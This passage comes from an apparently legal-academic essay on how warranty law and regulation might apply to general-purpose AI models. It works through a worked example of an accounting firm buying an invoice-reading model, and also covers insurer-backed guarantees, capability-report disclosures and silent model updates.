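The position is less clear for a system that can do many jobs when its provider specifies none of them. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out two views. Providers can argue that a possible use is not an intended one, so most of the responsibility belongs to the customer who chose it. Regulators might answer that a provider whose acceptable use policy includes a high-risk use has acknowledged that use.

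The second view could discourage honest reporting. Suppose a developer tests its model on job applications and finds that it ranks them badly. If mentioning recruitment made recruitment an intended purpose, the developer would have a good reason to withhold the result. Regulators could avoid this by distinguishing between promoting a use and reporting that the model does it badly. They have some time to settle this, because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028.

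### Reports of dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether their models could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These results are not promises to buyers, and it would be perverse to treat them as warranties. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into eight of ten test networks with safeguards off, and then sells a version that refuses to try. A customer could complain that the product was not as described, and the developer would have to pay for selling a safer model than the one it reported on. It would probably stop publishing such reports.

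The main danger here is that a developer will understate what its model can do, and most of the people harmed would have had no part in the sale. The law could provide that such reports neither create nor change a warranty, as the 1998 Act did for many Year 2000 statements. This protection should not apply when a developer uses the result to sell. If it cites the eight networks in a brochure for security firms, which break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, the figure is an ordinary sales claim.

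Public authorities are better placed than buyers to police the reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is narrower than the 1998 Act's, which also protected careless statements.

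The largest developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, so they can't avoid the rule by saying nothing. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The ban does not help an accounting firm that receives a false claim about expense forms, because a wrong total is not a catastrophe in this sense. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new model it covers, and a buyer could cite that list as evidence of the model's ordinary purposes.

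### Guarantees backed by an insurer

Developers could offer warranties without waiting for courts or legislatures to act. A developer could guarantee the accounting firm that its model will correctly read at least 80 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 of the firm's own forms, promise to pay $300,000 if the model falls short, and buy insurance against that payout. The guarantee would cover the firm's actual work, but the developer would take on that risk only for customers whose forms it had examined.

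The insurer would have a strong reason to check the developer's figures, because it would lose money if it accepted an inflated score. If its own tests on a trial batch suggested a 5 per cent chance of missing the target, the expected payment would be $15,000. At a 40 per cent chance, it would be $120,000, and the premium would rise accordingly. A buyer could therefore learn more from the premium than from the score, if the developer agreed to reveal the premium.

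American developers would have to design such guarantees carefully. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) warns that state laws differ on whether a performance guarantee is insurance. It advises companies to avoid making their guarantee programmes look like insurance, and to define clearly what the product does and what the guarantee covers. A guarantee for expense forms should at least fix the model version, the settings and the method of choosing the sample, or the parties will dispute them later.

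Insurers would also worry about many customers making claims at once. A house fire usually doesn't damage most of the other houses an insurer covers, but a faulty update to a popular model could affect every customer on the same day. If an insurer backed 200 guarantees like the accounting firm's, claims on all of them would cost it $60 million. An insurer might therefore limit how many guarantees it backs for one model, or insist on testing each update first. Small customers would probably go without guarantees, because testing the chatbot for a furniture shop that pays $1,000 a month could easily cost more than the guarantee was worth.

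## Five standards of fitness applied to one purchase

An accounting firm receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 8,000 are printed and 2,000 handwritten. The firm describes the invoices to the developer of several general-purpose AI models, explains that it wants to stop typing in the details, and asks which model to buy. The developer recommends one. The model report gives an accuracy of 97 per cent on printed invoices and doesn't mention handwritten ones, which the model reads correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

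The firm expected about 300 failures a month. It gets 640, of which 240 come from the printed invoices and 400 from the handwritten ones. If each failure costs $12 to find and correct, the extra 340 cost $4,080 a month. Suppose a court applies the law of sale and the contract excludes nothing. The firm's chance of recovering any of this money then depends on which of five standards of fitness the court uses.

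### The lowest quality commonly sold

Under the rule in Kendall, the developer wins easily, because the model only has to suit one of its ordinary uses and it reads printed invoices well. Proving that reading handwriting is also an ordinary use wouldn't help the firm. The firm could win only by showing that models that read handwriting cost substantially more and that it paid the higher price.

A developer held to this standard would have little reason to test its models on handwriting. It would do best to call everything it sells a "general-purpose AI model", since a vague description allows comparison with the weakest products on the market.

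### All common purposes

Under the standard Britain adopted in 1994, the firm has a decent claim whatever it told the developer. It would have to show that businesses commonly buy such models to read handwritten documents, and that a reasonable person would not be satisfied with 80 per cent. If comparable models at a similar price read 90 per cent of handwritten invoices, the firm should win. If they all read about 80 per cent, the court would need another test, such as whether the model saves any work compared with typing.

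The developer would respond with warnings. A warning such as "Not suitable for handwriting" is useful, but a general-purpose model has hundreds of common uses, and a developer responsible for all of them might list hundreds of exclusions that few buyers would read.

### The purpose the firm described

The firm's case is strongest under the fitness warranty, because the firm described the handwriting, asked for advice and followed it. Emails and notes of calls would prove most of this.

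The UCC would make it difficult for the developer to argue that promising 97 per cent on printed invoices meant promising nothing about other invoices. Under the provision reprinted in the New York State Senate's *Cumulation and Conflict of Warranties Express or Implied*, a court must treat warranties as cumulative if it reasonably can. An express warranty does not displace the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, even if the two conflict.

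The parties would then argue about how accurate the model had to be. The firm would say it can't tell which fifth of the handwritten invoices are wrong, so it has to check all 2,000. The developer would answer that the firm can't tell which printed invoices are wrong either, and was content with 3 errors in every 100. That shows the firm accepted some errors, but it hardly shows that the firm accepted nearly seven times as many.

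If the firm won, it might not recover the full $4,080 a month. *Efficient Remedies for Breach of Warranty* (Chapman and Meurer, 1989) explains that damages usually depend on what the goods would have been worth as warranted. If a reasonably fit model would read 90 per cent of the handwriting, the firm should have had 200 handwriting failures instead of 400, so its loss is $2,400 a month.

Next time, a sensible developer would ask for a sample of the invoices, test the model on them and write the result into the order form. A more nervous developer would tell its sales staff to stop recommending models, though it might lose customers to competitors that still recommend them.

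### The published score

If the court asks only whether the model matches its published evaluation, someone has to repeat the test on printed invoices with the version and settings in the model report. The test costs little to run, and nobody has to decide what is reasonable. If both tests use 1,000 invoices, a repeat score of 96 per cent could easily differ from the published score by chance, but 93 per cent would be strong evidence that the firm had received something worse than what the developer tested.

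On these facts the model scores 97 per cent again and the developer wins, because it made no claim about handwriting. That could change if a salesperson had shown the firm the model reading six handwritten invoices perfectly, since the firm could argue that the demonstration was a sample of the model's work. A model that reads 80 per cent of handwritten invoices correctly would get six in a row right about a quarter of the time. The developer would have been safer publishing the 80 per cent figure in the model report, because under the New York provision an exact figure displaces an inconsistent sample.

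Without such a demonstration, the developer has no legal reason to publish it. This standard would mainly encourage developers to word claims narrowly and keep selling the version they tested.

### A defect the developer knew about

Under a rule like section 3.05(b) of the software Principles, the case would depend on the developer's internal records. If the developer had measured the 80 per cent before the sale and not disclosed it, the firm could use those records to prove knowledge. The 340 extra failures a month are probably material to a buyer that wanted to stop typing.

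The developer's best defence is that the defect was not hidden. If the firm had tried 20 handwritten invoices, it would have had about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A rule about hidden defects is therefore better suited to rare, serious faults than to a weakness this common. Still, the firm should probably win, because the developer knew about the bad result when it recommended the model and so has little ground to complain that the firm did not check.

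The developer wins if it never tested handwriting, so it has a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort liability to discourage developers from investigating dangerous capabilities in a similar way, and wants government bodies or independent experts to ensure that they investigate properly. Such oversight would be excessive for invoices, where customers can apply much of the same pressure by asking for a handwriting score before they buy.

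### If the firm never mentioned handwriting

Suppose the firm had asked only for a model to read invoices. British law would still treat that as a particular purpose, and anyone selling a model to read business documents should expect some of them to contain handwriting.

The difficulty is deciding how much handwriting is normal. If a typical business gets 2 per cent of its invoices in handwriting, the model will fail on 334 of its 10,000 invoices, barely more than the 300 expected from the published score. The developer could say that the model is reasonably fit to read invoices as businesses normally receive them, and that a firm with ten times as much handwriting should have mentioned it. That is a good answer, particularly because the model report said "printed". The firm's claim about a known defect is also weaker because the developer did not know about this use.

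### If the firm ran its own trial

An American buyer who tries a product before buying it can lose implied warranties. Under *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate, 2014), a buyer who has examined the goods or a sample "as fully as he desired", or has refused to examine them, gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. According to the drafters' comments, the seller must have demanded the examination, so ignoring an offer of a free trial is not a refusal.

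Suppose the firm tries the model on 50 invoices picked at random. About ten will be handwritten, and the model should fail on two of those. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is 87 per cent, so the firm would probably lose its implied warranties for handwriting. It might lose them even if the clerk running the trial picked only printed invoices, because the firm knew it also had handwritten ones and a sensible trial would have included some. But if the model also misread the currency on one invoice in 500, a trial of 50 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, and the firm would keep its warranties against that fault.

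The British Act is more favorable to the buyer, who loses the promise of satisfactory quality only for defects that its actual examination ought to have revealed. The separate promise of fitness has no such exception, although a thorough trial is evidence that the buyer relied on its own judgment.

Under the American rule, a firm that tests carelessly may end up with fewer rights than one that doesn't test at all, even though a trial is the cheapest way to find the problem. A developer can correct this by insisting that customers test the model on their own documents before they sign.

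The table shows the likely winner of the claim about handwriting.

| Standard | Firm described the handwriting | Firm never mentioned it | Firm's trial included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality commonly sold | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| All common purposes | Firm, if comparable models do better | Firm, if comparable models do better | Developer |
| Purpose made known and relied on | Firm | Probably developer | Developer in the US; arguable in Britain |
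| Published score | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Known, undisclosed defect | Firm, if the developer had measured it | Probably developer | Developer |

### If a builder supplied the tool

The firm might instead buy an invoice-reading tool from a downstream builder and claim against that builder. Like the builder of the customs tool, that builder would want to pass the loss on to the developer.

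In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg also make the developer responsible for testing the model in general and the builder responsible for testing it in its intended use. They add that a developer who fails to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations may still be liable for a problem that comes only from the context of use. They are writing about EU regulation and product liability, but this division of responsibility suits a sale too.

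They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model, so that anyone can check whether a fault was there before the changes. Suppose the original reads 92 per cent of the firm's 2,000 handwritten invoices and the builder's tool reads 80 per cent, because the builder shrinks the images to save money. The original would have failed on 160 invoices and the tool fails on 400, so the builder is responsible for the extra 240.

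### If the model changes after the sale

Warranties normally concern the condition of goods at delivery, but a subscriber's model can change at any time afterwards, sometimes without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 online model services for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of a reply. They found 37 suspected changes, almost all in openly published models that other companies were hosting, and none in OpenAI's 19 services.

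This kind of monitoring can cost as little as 14 cents a year, but fewer than a quarter of the services on one large marketplace supplied the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. Neither method would show whether the model had become better or worse at reading handwriting. To find out, the firm would need to keep a few hundred old invoices with the correct answers and test the model on them again.

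Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a more formal version, in which a business sets a minimum score for each important kind of task and adopts an update only if it meets every minimum. This works well when the business can decline the update. If the developer changes the model without changing its name, the business can use the test only to find any damage afterwards.

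An update can also raise a model's average score and still hurt some customers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on between 5 and 8.3 per cent of the questions in each, meaning that its success rate on those questions fell by at least 20 points and chance was an unlikely explanation. With the next upgrade, GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but hardly at all when the marker ignored small differences in format. A firm whose software expects "1250.00" could therefore have trouble with a new version that reads every total correctly but writes "$1,250".

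Suppose an update raises the accuracy of the firm's model from 97 to 98.5 per cent on printed invoices but lowers it from 80 to 70 per cent on handwritten ones. The typical business's failures fall from 334 to 207 a month, while the firm's rise from 640 to 720. The developer could honestly announce an improvement, and the model would still meet the published-score standard. The firm would have a better claim under the fitness warranty, since the developer made the change knowing that the firm had handwritten invoices, but only if the warranty lasts as long as the subscription.

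For EU consumers, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) requires a digital service supplied over a period to conform to the contract throughout that period, and it puts the burden of proof on the supplier. The supplier may make changes beyond those needed for conformity only under certain conditions, one of which is that the contract "provides a valid reason" for them. An accounting firm can't use the directive, but it could ask for similar terms.

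The firm could also ask to keep the old version for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises 60 days. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public software projects that replaced retired models and estimates that 82 per cent did so only after the shutdown. The figure was 89 per cent for Anthropic's models, but only about 13 per cent for an OpenAI product with a year's notice. Replacing that product meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead, and some of the late projects were probably not in active use. Even so, 60 days looks short for a firm that has to find and test a new model. Failures after a shutdown can also go unnoticed. One application in the study hid the error and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

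### Should the law imply any standard?

The best argument against an implied standard is that the firm knows its own invoices and can test a model cheaply. Checking 400 random invoices at two minutes each takes about 13 hours and measures overall accuracy to within about 2.4 percentage points. The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1981 that a warranty should put each loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That may be a buyer who can look for the product best suited to the job. Whitford's *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1982) also describes Priest's insurance argument that a broad warranty can make low-risk buyers pay for the others, as people who use a model to write poems might pay for people who use it to check contracts.

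In the invoice example, compensating the firm for every failure above 300 would cost the developer $4,080 a month, while compensating the typical business would cost $408. If the developer had equal numbers of both kinds of customer and spread the cost evenly, each would pay $2,244, and the typical business would pay $1,836 more than its own risk justified.

*Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (Schwartz and Scott, 2003) argues that when a contract between firms affects nobody else, the law should follow the firms' own preferences. *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) adds that businesses in many different trades will accept a court's rule for filling gaps in their contracts only if the rule works almost regardless of context. Market damages are one such rule, because a court can calculate them from two prices. But a court would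 have to learn what many kinds of customer do with a model to decide whether it suits all its common purposes.

Whitford replied that Priest had only part of the explanation. Buyers often don't know the terms of a warranty, so sellers can discourage claims with terms that nobody notices. Whitford had consumers in mind. An accounting firm can read a contract, but it may not think to test for a weakness it has never heard of. Leaving the testing to buyers is also wasteful. If 5,000 businesses each spend 13 hours on it, they spend 65,000 hours in total, much of it learning what the developer could have found with one good test. An update may force them to start again.

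Priest's point about insurance is a strong objection to requiring fitness for all common purposes, but a much weaker one to the fitness warranty. To get the warranty's protection, a firm with many handwritten documents has to tell the developer about them. The developer can then charge it more, recommend another model or turn it away, so the typical business pays nothing extra.

Schwartz and Sepe (2026) argue that sophisticated commercial parties should control terms that the law now makes compulsory. In America the fitness warranty is already optional between businesses, so their argument doesn't settle what a court should presume when a firm describes its invoices, the developer recommends a model, and nobody mentions a warranty. The court should presume that the warranty applies. If the developer doesn't want to give one, it can say so in one sentence, and the firm will know that it needs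 to spend the 13 hours.
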